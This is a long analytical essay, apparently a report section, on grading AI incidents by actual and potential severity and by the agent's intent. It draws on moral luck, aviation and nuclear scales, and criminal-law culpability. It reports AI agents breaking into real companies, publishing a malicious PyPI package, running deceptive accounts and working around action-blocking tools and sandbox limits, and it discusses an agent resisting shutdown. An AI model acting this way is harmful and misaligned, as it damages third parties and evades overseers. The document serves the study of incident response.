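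Grouping is less useful for continuous harm, because the alarm would never stop. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying the way banks handle fraud. A bank expects some losses, measures them continuously and escalates when they exceed a set tolerance. To do the same for chatbots, companies would have to agree on categories of harm, monitor them continuously and choose the levels or changes that trigger a response. Most of the necessary data belongs to the developers, who might set baselines that suit them. A tolerance could also make a high but steady level of harm look normal, so it would need a fixed ceiling as well as a test for sudden increases.

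*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that a rise in reports is hard to interpret. Reports may increase because journalists are paying more attention, more people are using AI, or AI is doing more harm per use. The paper proposes estimating total harm and total exposure separately, as epidemiologists do, and comparing how fast each is growing. For example, if harmful conversations doubled while relevant conversations tripled, the harm per conversation would have fallen by a third.

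Their case study examines conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, US users' suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In the AI Incident Database, they found two matching entries for 2024, covering two cases. The 12 entries they found for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, because some described reports about large numbers of users. The number of entries rose sixfold and the number of cases at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase measures how much more dangerous the chatbots had become.

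### Psychological harm and harms of different kinds

The MIT tracker's original ten categories did not include psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues found that distress, emotional dependence and violations of dignity matched none of the levels, even where regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe. The tracker has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (damage to people's knowledge and beliefs) and child sexual exploitation and abuse, for a total of 13 categories.

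Adding a new category leaves open how to rate content that affects people differently. A chatbot that agrees with a strange belief may do little harm to most users but a great deal to someone with psychosis. Gomez and colleagues propose a vulnerability modifier, which would adjust an incident's rating according to who was affected. They note that developers already try to predict users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk, but don't use this information in severity ratings.

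Combining different kinds of harm is even harder. Mylius does not claim that a 3 for privacy is as bad as a 3 for physical harm. Grading an incident by its highest rating avoids this comparison, but it gives an incident with five 3s the same grade as an incident with one. Adding the ratings would not work either, because they are ranks rather than amounts. For physical harm, level 2 involves no deaths and level 4 can involve a million, so two level 2 ratings are not equivalent to one level 4 rating.

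Giudici and colleagues count how many incidents fall at each level, without treating the levels as quantities. They measure how unevenly those counts are spread across the direct, indirect and inferred ratings together. Environmental harm scores highest on this index, at 0.4612, and they suggest that the top categories may deserve closer examination. But environmental harm leads because hardly any incident in the collection did serious environmental damage. If every incident had a rating of 1 on all three, the formula would give about 0.4619. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean greater severity.

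Stix and colleagues convert every harm into money, which produces a single total. They concede that cost may be an imperfect measure and suggest alternatives, such as rating the damage to each affected person's health from 0 to 1 and adding up the results. Any common unit involves a judgment about how much one kind of harm matters compared with another. Gomez and colleagues add that easily counted harms, such as deaths and property damage, fit such systems better than diffuse ones, and so tend to get more attention from institutions.

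## Near misses and harm that could have happened

The main objection to grading incidents by harm done is that harm depends partly on luck. If the maintainer in AISI's case had approved the malicious code, the agent would have behaved no worse, but the incident might have scored higher than 1. A harm scale can therefore make a near miss look trivial even when it exposes a serious weakness.

### Moral luck and outcome bias

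The philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *Moral Luck* (1979) discusses this problem. One example is a truck driver who has neglected to have the brakes checked. The neglect is a small fault if the driver never has to brake suddenly. But if a child runs into the road and dies because the brakes were bad, the driver will feel responsible for the death, and other people will agree, even though the driver was equally careless in both cases. Most people think nobody deserves blame for what they can't control, but they also blame the driver more if the child dies. Nagel called this moral luck and did not think there was an easy way to give up either belief.

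The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey studied a related habit in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). Outcome bias means judging a decision by how it turned out, when the person deciding could not have known the result. In their first experiment, 20 undergraduates rated decisions in 15 medical cases. In one case, a doctor chose to operate on a 55-year-old man with heart trouble. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision more highly if the man lived than if he died, although the risk was the same in both versions. Baron and Hershey found the same pattern with gambles for money. Students who were asked about outcomes said they should not affect the ratings, but outcomes affected their ratings anyway.

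The students knew everything the doctor knew, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from its result. People who investigate AI incidents usually know less than that, so a bad result can be evidence that the safeguards were weak. A good result is much weaker evidence that the safeguards were strong, just as 92 in 100 patients survive an operation with an 8% risk of death whether or not operating was a good decision.

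### Two incidents that could have gone further

In AISI's case, the maintainer was lucky. Reuters (2026) identified the person who raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas. Demir had been rejected for more than 20 internships and was looking for open-source projects to work on when he found the agent's proposed change to myNetwork, a network-scanning program. He posted a warning that it contained malware. Two accounts run by the agent replied that the code was harmless, and Demir began to doubt himself. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), he then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help check it, and confirmed that he had been right. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

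Maintainers normally review changes before accepting them, so this one might have refused even without the warning. But the agent also tried to get around the review by emailing malicious downloads to steal GitHub credentials, which would have let it approve the change itself. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a suspicious outsider tested the code. On an ordinary computer, the same test would have given the agent access to someone's files. AISI concluded that in several cases human vigilance narrowly prevented harm, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

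It is unclear whether this event should be classed as an incident or a hazard. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), classes it as an incident, and the AI-generated explanation describes the attempted sabotage and the fake identities as harm to "the software community". That label fits the OECD's definition if deceiving people is itself a harm, but if only the consequences of the deception count, the event was a near miss and should be classed as a hazard.

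In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped attacking when it recognized the name of a real company, but it seems to have stopped by luck. It had tried to enter several neighboring systems and had got into one, according to a correction Anthropic made on September 10. When Anthropic reran the session from the point where the model had stopped, for up to ten actions each time, the model backed off in only 5.5% of the reruns. Judged only by the original outcome, it would look like a model that respects limits once it notices them. It never backed off when the researchers replaced the company's name with a fictitious one, and it always did when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real.

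If the model had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, the chance that it was still attacking after *n* stretches would be 0.945ⁿ, which is about 57% after 100 actions and 6% after 500. The attack would then probably have stopped eventually, though only after many more actions. But the stretches may not be independent. If the model either stops at once or has settled on continuing, around 94% of the runs could go on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

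The reruns are much better evidence than the single run that happened to end well, but they have limits. Another Claude model made up the outside systems' responses, and each rerun started with a long record of attacks already in the tested model's context, which may have encouraged it to continue attacking.

### How nuclear power and aviation grade near misses

Other industries have graded near misses for decades. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which the International Atomic Energy Agency and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced in 1990, runs from 0 to 7. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Raters consider harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers that contain radiation inside a plant, and defence in depth, which means having several independent protections so that no single failure causes an accident. An event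 can get a rating for the loss of some of these protections even if no radiation escapes.

For many facilities other than working power reactors, raters first ask how bad the consequences could be if every protection failed, then count the layers of protection that remained. If the worst consequences would be level 5 or higher, an event gets a 1 if three layers remained, a 2 if two remained, and a 3 if one or none did. If the worst would be only level 3 or 4, each rating drops by one. Raters can add a level for aggravating factors such as a poor safety culture, but an event cannot go above 3 on defence in depth alone. A 1989 fire at the Vandellós nuclear plant in Spain got a 3 because it disabled several safety systems, although it released no radiation.

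Airlines can use a method called event risk classification, which a working group of aviation safety specialists published in 2010. The analyst answers two questions about an event. If it had escalated into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been? And how effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that accident? The answers give a score:

| Most credible accident | Effective barriers | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
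|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft or several deaths | 50 | 102 | 500 | 2,500 |
| Major: one or two deaths, or major damage | 10 | 21 | 100 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident possible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Not effective" applies to events in which only luck or exceptional skill prevented the accident. A near miss between two airliners scores 2,500 if only chance prevented a collision, even though every passenger lands safely. If a working safety system was still likely to separate them, the score could be as low as 50.

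The INES manual excludes security events and malicious acts meant to expose people to radiation. The aviation questions have no such exclusion, so an analyst could answer them for a sabotaged aircraft. But the international rules on aviation accident investigation leave injuries that people inflict on themselves or each other out of the definition of an accident, and they require investigators who suspect unlawful interference to inform the security authorities.

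AI agents fit neither group well. Nobody at OpenAI or AISI planned the attacks, so they resemble accidents, but the agents chose targets and planned their steps as an intruder would. Counting barriers also works best when they fail independently. OpenAI's agents found a new route to the internet within days of losing the old one, so two remaining barriers may offer less protection against a persistent agent than against a mechanical fault, which does not search for another way out.

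### An escalation framework for AI incidents

The framework that groups related AI incidents also allows for near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out its eight criteria. The possible results are "escalate", "alert" (which provides information or support) and no action.

Assessors apply eight criteria in order. They first check whether AI helped to cause the event and whether the event falls within the framework's scope. The third criterion lists conditions that trigger immediate escalation. If none applies, assessors look for a pattern of related incidents, rate the type and severity of the harm, and consider whether it could spread across borders and whether it is reversible. The last criterion covers near misses and warnings of hazards, including whether the existing controls were adequate, so an event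 that did little harm can still get a response.

The immediate triggers do not require confirmed harm. They include expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; the theft of a dangerous model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model); and an AI system that has evaded its developer's control. Gomez and colleagues argue that waiting for harm would be too late. A developer can see that someone has copied its model but may never learn what the thief does with it. They also point out that developers are often the only ones who can see a hazard before it does harm, but have the least incentive to report it.

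In the researchers' trial, five of the ten incidents were classified as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as no action. Those to escalate were the Grok images, the chatbot cases, a state-backed spying campaign that used Claude, and two incidents linked to Russian disinformation.

One of the two alerts was a strong near miss. Security researchers got into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in less than three minutes. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million tokens that programs use to log in. If criminals had found the database first, they could have done far more damage.

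The other alert involved an autonomous coding agent. After a software maintainer rejected its proposed change, the agent researched the maintainer and attacked him publicly. This sounds much like the later AISI case. Gomez and colleagues did not make autonomy a separate criterion because they thought the trigger for evading control already covers the cases that need escalation. They also left out novelty, which they thought was not enough to justify an international response. An alert may still seem a weak response to an AI system that attacked a person on its own initiative. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or underlying model, so nobody could rerun it to find out how much further it might have gone.

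The framework dates from April 2026, before the summer's break-ins. OpenAI's agents would probably trigger immediate escalation under its wording because they evaded their developer's control. The AISI agent is harder to classify because it deceived real people, but AISI had given it internet access and it never broke out of its sandbox. If the trigger requires an escape, the case might again end as an alert.

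Assessors also apply the near-miss criterion only after they have established that AI was involved. An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which Indian authorities stopped, got no action because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. This requirement is sensible for a framework about AI incidents, but it could exclude a serious near miss early in an investigation.

### Estimating what the malicious code could have done

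An analyst can use aviation's two questions to estimate the potential severity of the AISI case. The first step is to choose the point where events could have gone differently. Here, the maintainer would have approved the agent's change to myNetwork, and everything else would have stayed the same.

The next step is to estimate how many people would have been affected. The change contained a dropper, a small program that installs other malicious software, so anyone who updated myNetwork could have run it. AISI found the change on July 28, so the malicious version would probably have been available for days rather than months. If, for illustration, 20 to 2,000 people had installed it and checking and cleaning each computer cost $200, the total would be $4,000 to $400,000, which is a 1 or 2 for financial loss on the MIT scale.

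The agent might also have used its new access to do more harm. It was trying to control one machine in the exercise and attacked myNetwork because it wrongly inferred that the project's developer was connected to that machine. The developer's email domain also appeared in the test network's records. The agent might have ignored everyone else's computers, though in Anthropic's incident the same model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's live database. A similar theft from a myNetwork user could have exposed personal data, which would score 2 for privacy, or 3 if the database was large.

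The second question is how much stood in the way:

| Possible barrier | Its state during the attack |
|---|---|
| Limits on internet access | Absent, because AISI had allowed full access |
| Developer's misuse filters | Switched off for the test |
| Monitoring that could block actions as they happened | Absent |
| Warning from another GitHub user | Worked, but depended on a student finding the change |
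| Maintainer's review | Worked after the warning |
| AISI's general security monitoring | Worked, but only after the agent had opened the malicious change |

A reasonable estimate of the potential severity is 2, possibly 3, modestly above the actual severity of 1. The weakness of the barriers is more worrying than the size of the likely loss. On the aviation grid, an event with a minor credible outcome scores 2 if the barriers were effective and 20 if they were minimal. The score should be closer to 2 if the maintainer would have refused the code anyway.

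### Ruling out far-fetched catastrophes

If incidents are graded by the worst harm anyone can imagine, every escape could get the highest grade, because an agent that reaches the internet might attack a hospital or a power grid. The scale would then be useless for deciding which escapes need urgent attention.

The word "credible" is meant to prevent this. An assessor should start from the model's actual abilities, access and remaining time, change as few facts as possible, and say which ones have changed. Experts who spoke to Reuters called the AISI case particularly disturbing because attacks on software suppliers can spread widely. In 2020, for example, the SolarWinds attack gave Russian spies access to US government networks by compromising software that large organisations relied on. But for myNetwork to cause similar damage, important organisations would have had to install it, the agent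 would have had to exploit its access to them, and the attack would have had to go unnoticed for much longer. Each extra assumption makes the scenario a less credible basis for grading this event, though the method could still be very dangerous against a different target.

INES also caps events that affect only defence in depth at level 3, so a near miss cannot outrank an accident that released a large amount of radiation. Aviation has no such cap, so a near collision can get the maximum score. That makes sense when airlines use the score to choose what to investigate first, but the score would be misleading as a public measure of damage. An AI scale could avoid the problem by giving actual and potential severity as separate numbers.

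Judging whether a potential harm was credible is still harder for AI than for aircraft, because aviation analysts can draw on decades of accidents, while only a few AI agents have attacked outside organisations on their own. Two careful assessors could grade the same escape differently, and readers can judge between them only if both state their assumptions.

### What the model would have done next

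Judging an incident's potential severity appears to involve judging the agent's intent, although the method was supposed to avoid that by focusing on outcomes. What could have happened after an agent got into a system depends partly on what the agent would have done there, as the myNetwork estimate illustrates.

To estimate the harm that could have happened, investigators need to know the model's disposition, which is its tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. They can measure this without knowing its motive, which is the goal it acts for. Salt, for example, has a disposition to dissolve in water but no motive for doing so. Similarly, investigators can estimate how often a model continues an attack by running it many times, without deciding whether its motive is to get a high score or do damage, or whether it has a motive at all.

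Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, found that a model's disposition can differ from its stated views, so someone who only asks for those views can badly underestimate what it is likely to do. They restarted the AISI attack in a simulation, using an edited summary of the model's earlier work, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. As the evidence accumulated, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every observed sample, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

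Dispositions also affect how much protection a barrier provides. Anthropic tested its coding product's tool for blocking dangerous actions, which would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. In a limited number of reruns, Mythos 5 often tried to work around the blocks, though in fairly simple ways, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. The barrier therefore deserves a higher rating against Opus 4.7, and an assessor can conclude this without knowing what either model was trying to achieve.

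A model's disposition can change with the situation, so an estimate for one set of circumstances may not apply to another. Anthropic's internal model usually kept attacking when researchers restarted it near the end of its session. But when they gave it a permitted way to abandon a broken task, it quit every time within four turns of discovering that its target had gone. Simulations can also make a model seem safer than it is. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in AISI's reruns, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it suspected that its alignment was being tested.

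Knowing an agent's motive is more useful when no one has rerun the incident under the circumstances in question. Suppose two agents attack a company equally often while looking for a flag, one because it wants the flag and the other because it wants lasting access to the company's network. During the search, they have the same dispositions and could credibly do the same harm. Once they find the flag, only the second has a reason to continue. An assessor who has tested both agents only during the search would need to know their motives, or run another test, to predict what each would do afterwards.

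## What intent means for an AI model

The two agents searching for a flag had the same intention, to get into the company's network, but different motives. An agent's intention is what it sets out to do, including the steps it takes as means to something else, and its motive is the further goal those steps serve.

### Intention and motive

A burglar who wants only money still intends to break into the house. Likewise, a model that breaks into a system only to pass a test still intends to break in. Wanting the test's solutions is a plausible motive for the attack on Hugging Face, but it is no reason to think the agents broke in by accident.

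Motive can affect how harshly people judge an act. A court may be more lenient with someone who stole food for a hungry child than with someone who stole it to sell, but both committed theft.

A mistaken belief is different, because it can change what someone intended. A diner who takes a stranger's coat, thinking it is their own, intends to take that coat but doesn't intend to take someone else's property. An agent that thinks a server is part of its exercise intends to break into that server but doesn't intend to break into a real company. The agent's belief about the target, if it really held it, therefore bears on whether it intended to do anything wrong, while the fact that it only wanted the flag does not.

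### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to separate means from side effects. Bob intends the fire because he needs it to get the money. He foresees the loss of the car but doesn't intend it, because it doesn't help him get the money.

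The doctrine of double effect gives this distinction moral weight. Philosophers usually trace it to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. In its usual form, the doctrine holds that causing harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing an important enough good can be permissible, even when causing the same harm as a means to that good would be wrong. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a weapons factory knowing that some civilians nearby will die, and another kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrender.

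The doctrine doesn't excuse Bob, because insurance fraud is not a good enough reason to destroy a car. A test score is not a good enough reason to break into a company either. In both cases the harm is instrumental, meaning the agent caused it as a means to a goal or accepted it as a side effect, but did not want it for its own sake. The agents that attacked Hugging Face needed its credentials, so taking them was a means, while the clean-up that followed was a side effect.

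A side effect can also become a means. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 read in a document that a user of its simulated target regularly installed a Python package whose name nobody had registered on PyPI. The model published malicious code under that name and waited for the target to install it. Other systems ran the code as a side effect, and the model then used credentials that one of them leaked. Opus 4.7's deletion of the account is harder to classify, because it may have been meant to help the model find the flag or may have been a by-product of testing which commands the application would accept.

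The distinction helps predict how an agent will respond to safeguards. Bob would not mind if Alice moved her car, but he would relight the fire if it went out. Similarly, an agent has no reason to interfere with a backup that protects data it might damage as a side effect. But it does have a reason to get around a barrier between it and something it needs. Mythos 5 often tried to do this when Anthropic's tool blocked its actions.

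### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal law has a finer scale for what a person had in mind. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes from the American Law Institute, has four grades of culpability. From most to least culpable, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* orders them, they are:

| Grade | Definition, shortened | Example with an AI agent |
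|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to do the act or cause the result | The agent sets out to get into a database |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that a circumstance exists, or that a result is practically certain | The agent is aware that nobody has given it permission |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The agent thinks the database may belong to a real company and carries on |
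| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | The agent never considers who owns the database, though the signs are plain |

For both recklessness and negligence, the conduct must also fall far below what the law expects of a person in that situation.

LawShelf, a legal education site, illustrates the top two grades with a woman who puts a bomb on a plane to kill two of its hundred passengers. She kills those two purposely and the other 98 knowingly, because she knows the 98 will die but does not want them to. Causing a side effect that one knows is nearly certain therefore ranks just below causing a result on purpose.

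Under the Code, the required mental state applies separately to each element of an offence. For an offence of gaining access to a computer without authorisation, it applies to both the access and the lack of authorisation. The agents in the 2026 incidents all tried to gain access on purpose, so they differ mainly in what they seem to have believed about authorisation. Any grade given to the agents is an analogy, because the Code covers people and, in some cases, corporations.

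**Mythos 5** is the hardest to place. Under the Code, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes the opposite. The model kept stating that it was in a simulation, and if that was sincere, it rules out knowledge. Recklessness fits better, at least at the start. Around the time it settled on its plan, the model usually acknowledged, when asked, that its actions might affect the real world. In one rerun with added evidence that PyPI was real, it considered that possibility and wrote "proceeding regardless". It acknowledged the risk less often as the session went on, so its state may have been closer to negligence by the time it published the package. Anthropic calls the model's assessment of its surroundings negligent because the model never tested them systematically. Courts can be stricter with people who avoid finding out the truth. *The Phantom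 Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) lists "willful blindness" among the doctrines that allow a court to treat someone as having intended a result they did not consciously aim for.

Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its website was reachable and its name nearly matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic reran key moments, the model questioned who owned the site or whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. That looks like negligence about authorisation. If the definition of an offence doesn't specify a mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness, so a person who honestly made the same mistake would have a defence, though they would still have to convince a jury that they had copied hundreds of real users' details without wondering whether they were allowed to.

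**The Hugging Face agents** can't all have the same grade of intent. One agent wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" and then continued. It was aware of at least a risk that it lacked authorisation, which suggests recklessness, or knowledge if it thought this was highly probable. But about 700 agents took part, and the reasoning of one is weak evidence about the rest.

Anthropic also describes Opus 4.7 as reckless, but it uses the word for any willingness to take harmful actions while narrowly pursuing a task. Under the Code, a model that never noticed the risk would not be reckless. Readers who know the legal meaning could therefore think Anthropic is claiming that the model was aware of the risk.

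### What could make a claim about a model's intention true

The Code's definitions refer to a "conscious object" and to risks that a person "consciously disregards". If those words require experience, nobody can say with confidence whether a language model ever meets the definitions. But intention can be defined without mentioning experience.

One account of intent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, author of *The Intentional Stance* (1987). Taking the intentional stance means explaining a system's behavior by its goals and beliefs because that predicts the behavior better than a description of its mechanism does. Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves better by asking which piece it is trying to capture than by tracing the electricity through its circuits. On this view, "the agent was trying to get the flag" is a good description if it predicts what the agent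 will do when someone moves the flag or blocks the route.

Gervais and Nay, who study law and AI, tested for this behavior by asking an agent to build a small web server with a login system. They kept breaking its environment with up to four kinds of failure, such as missing software or corrupted configuration files. In 50 trials, the agent rarely repeated a failed command and never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure were combined, apparently because small fixes were useless and it had to find a new approach. Courts often treat such persistence in people as evidence of purpose. The result supports the idea that agents have goals, but because the task was ordinary programming, it doesn't show that they would do harm to reach them.

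The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer has at most derived intentionality, because any meaning in its states comes from the people who designed it. Gervais and Nay reply that the law has never required an entity's intent to originate in that entity, since courts attribute intent to corporations. Searle's argument is also less convincing for an agent's plans than for its assigned goal. For example, OpenAI gave its agents the goal of solving the tasks, but nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target.

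A model may not have one consistent set of beliefs and goals. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' motives, suggests that a model could be "split-brained", with a thought present at one point in its text and absent at another. To avoid this problem, the essay defines a motivation as a simple factor that helps to explain a model's behavior in many situations. By that definition, a single break-in is poor evidence of a motivation, however clear the agent's reasoning looks.

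### A counterfactual test

Ward and colleagues define intent more precisely. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have been just as willing to do something else that was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Bob intended to get the insurance money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

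In the formal version, the agent follows a policy π, which is a rule for choosing actions, and could have followed an alternative π̂. Let *U* be how much the agent values the result, and let *Y* be the outcomes in question. The main condition is

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π̂, with *Y* fixed as π would have made it],

where E is the expected value. A further condition requires *Y* to be as small as possible, which keeps side effects from slipping in alongside the outcomes that mattered. The full definition also limits *Y* to the circumstances in which the agent's choice made a difference, so that lucky accidents don't count.

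For example, suppose an agent values reading a flag in a database at 10 points and loses 1 point for the effort of breaking in. Breaking in is worth 9 points and doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent were sure to have access to the database anyway, it could skip the break-in, read the flag and get 10 points. That is more than the 9 points from breaking in, so the agent intended to gain access. If the company were sure to face a large clean-up bill anyway, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and the agent would still break in, so it did not intend the bill.

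The definition covers means as well as final goals. In another of the paper's examples, a robot has the task of fetching coffee. It intentionally gets the beans, runs the espresso machine and resists being switched off. It resists only because it can't deliver the coffee if someone turns it off.

Researchers rarely know what a model values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral test. They guarantee an outcome and see whether the model changes its behavior. They told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and it hinted at a yellow fruit. When the user had already said the word, it stopped hinting. When the user said "apple" instead, it kept hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

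The test can also mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead not have recognized what the text was about until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have shifted the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. A rerun of a break-in would have the same problem, because a message that gives the agent the flag might also make it suspect a test.

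The behavioral test matches the formal definition only for an agent that would make the best choice for its goals however its surroundings changed. Language models meet that condition approximately at best. The definition also leaves out side effects that the agent knew were almost certain, so using it alone would put the 98 other passengers on the plane in the same category as accident victims.

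### The case for objective standards

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue against looking for a model's intentions. They say current AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do, so laws that require intent could let companies escape liability by using AI. For example, a court could find that a chatbot defamed someone but find no malice, because a chatbot has none.

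They propose a two-part solution. Where the law requires intention, it should presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where the law requires a person or company to have a guilty mind, the test should instead be whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Both standards are objective because they don't depend on what anyone was thinking.

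Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law often does consider people's state of mind. If speakers were liable for every false or threatening statement regardless of what they knew, many would keep quiet about things worth saying. AI programs have no freedom of speech to protect and can't be frightened into silence, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

Gervais and Nay think those who flatly deny AI intentions in this way underestimate how often the law already infers or invents intent. The two positions differ little in practice, because Ayres and Balkin would let courts attribute intentions to AI programs, and both pairs want people held responsible.

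Objective standards suit questions of compensation, but they are less useful for comparing incidents by intent. If every model intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, then Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 both intended to break into real companies, and we lose the difference that most concerned Anthropic. A standard of reasonable conduct is a little more useful. A careful human tester who reached a real company's website would have stopped and asked for permission, so Opus 4.7 fell short whatever it believed. But this standard can't distinguish a model that overlooked a warning from one that saw it and carried on, and those two models may behave very differently next time.

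### Schemes that classify by intent

Several classification schemes use intent without settling these questions. They differ most in whose intent they count.

The causal taxonomy in MIT's *The AI risk repository* (2024) labels a risk as intentional, unintentional or other, depending on whether the outcome was expected from pursuing a goal. The AI Incident Database applies the same categories to incidents and lists 416 as intentional, 560 as unintentional and 12 as other. The goal can belong to a person, so the 416 are not a count of AI systems meaning to do harm, and 193 of the incidents in the collection involve fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The categories are also ambiguous when a person and a model have different goals, as when Mythos 5 expected its package to run on other machines and Anthropic did not.

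Google DeepMind's scheme is closer to grading by the model's own intent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups risks by the kind of response they need into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, the scheme treats a bad action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realizing it.

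The difference matters because it changes the remedy. Suppose a model deletes the code that monitors it. If it was confused and only trying to make a program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands for a person's approval should be enough, but if it was trying to escape monitoring, it will look for a way around the filter. DeepMind's researchers expect ordinary engineering practices such as testing to prevent most AI mistakes, and they consider severe harm much less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment.

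This is narrower than Anthropic's sense of "misalignment". Anthropic calls Opus 4.7's behavior misaligned even though the model seems to have thought it had permission, which would make the attack a mistake in DeepMind's sense. The two-way split also has no obvious place for recklessness. A model that suspects it is on the real internet and carries on does not quite know that it is violating anyone's intent, but it is not simply unaware either.

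*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes a similar division for much larger events, in which regaining control would be extremely costly. Gruetzemacher calls a loss of control adversarial if an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental if it results from wider conditions, such as people becoming too dependent on AI or many systems interacting faster than anyone can supervise. Accidental cases call for circuit breakers, automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on stock exchanges. Adversarial cases call for measures that escalate step by step, because an intelligent opponent adapts to each one and may leave dormant copies of itself behind.

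In this framework, intent determines the kind of response but not its scale. Both kinds of event have the same three severity classes, and an event in the most severe class can justify shutting down critical infrastructure. None of the 2026 break-ins comes close to that level, but they suggest that "adversarial" should cover more than systems whose goal is power. Like the coffee robot, an agent whose only goal is a test score may resist control in order to get it, and a cut-off will not contain the agent if it can work around it.

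METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades intent on a scale. The catalogue began with a report covering February and March 2026 and lists 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It scores each incident for overreach, which is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, which covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Both scores have four tiers, based on how much oversight was needed to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier is for agents that stayed within the bounds of the task, and the highest is for those that could resist people actively investigating them or trying to shut them down.

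METR found both overreach and deception in 25 of the incidents, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. These numbers do not show how common such behavior is. Eighteen incidents came from METR's own tests, where it picked the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 21 came from documents Anthropic published about its models, so a developer that publishes less would look better. The scores also combine intent with ability. An agent scores for overreach only if it knowingly goes too far, but its score depends partly on how hard it would have been to stop.

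The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines cheating on an evaluation by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and does not try to determine whether the model understood that it did. This definition makes sense for measuring ability. Some agents taking a popular programming test found the answers in the project's stored history, and their scores would have been equally misleading whether they thought this was forbidden or good research. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of its instructions as a separate question.

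These schemes would classify the package that Mythos 5 published in different ways:

| Scheme | Whose intent counts | Likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | The person or AI system whose goal led to the outcome | Intentional for the model, unintentional for Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | The AI system's | Misalignment if it knew PyPI was real, a mistake if it did not |
| Gruetzemacher | The AI system's | Too small to count as a loss of control |
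| METR | The AI system's | Overreach, if it knew it was out of bounds; little or no deception, because Anthropic found no concealment |
| NIST | The evaluator's | Cheating, because the test was not supposed to involve the real internet |

### Two rankings of Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic rated the model's behavior in three of its four incidents from red (most concerning) to green (least concerning), and it calls these ratings subjective. Each model received three ratings, mostly for how it handled evidence that its targets were real or off limits. Anthropic did not rate the early Opus 4.6 incident, which it studied less closely, but it is less concerned about that incident than about the others.

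| Incident | Anthropic's color ratings | Order by concern about the model | Order by known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Red, red, orange | 1 | 2 |
| Internal research model | Orange, yellow, green | 2 | 3 or 4 |
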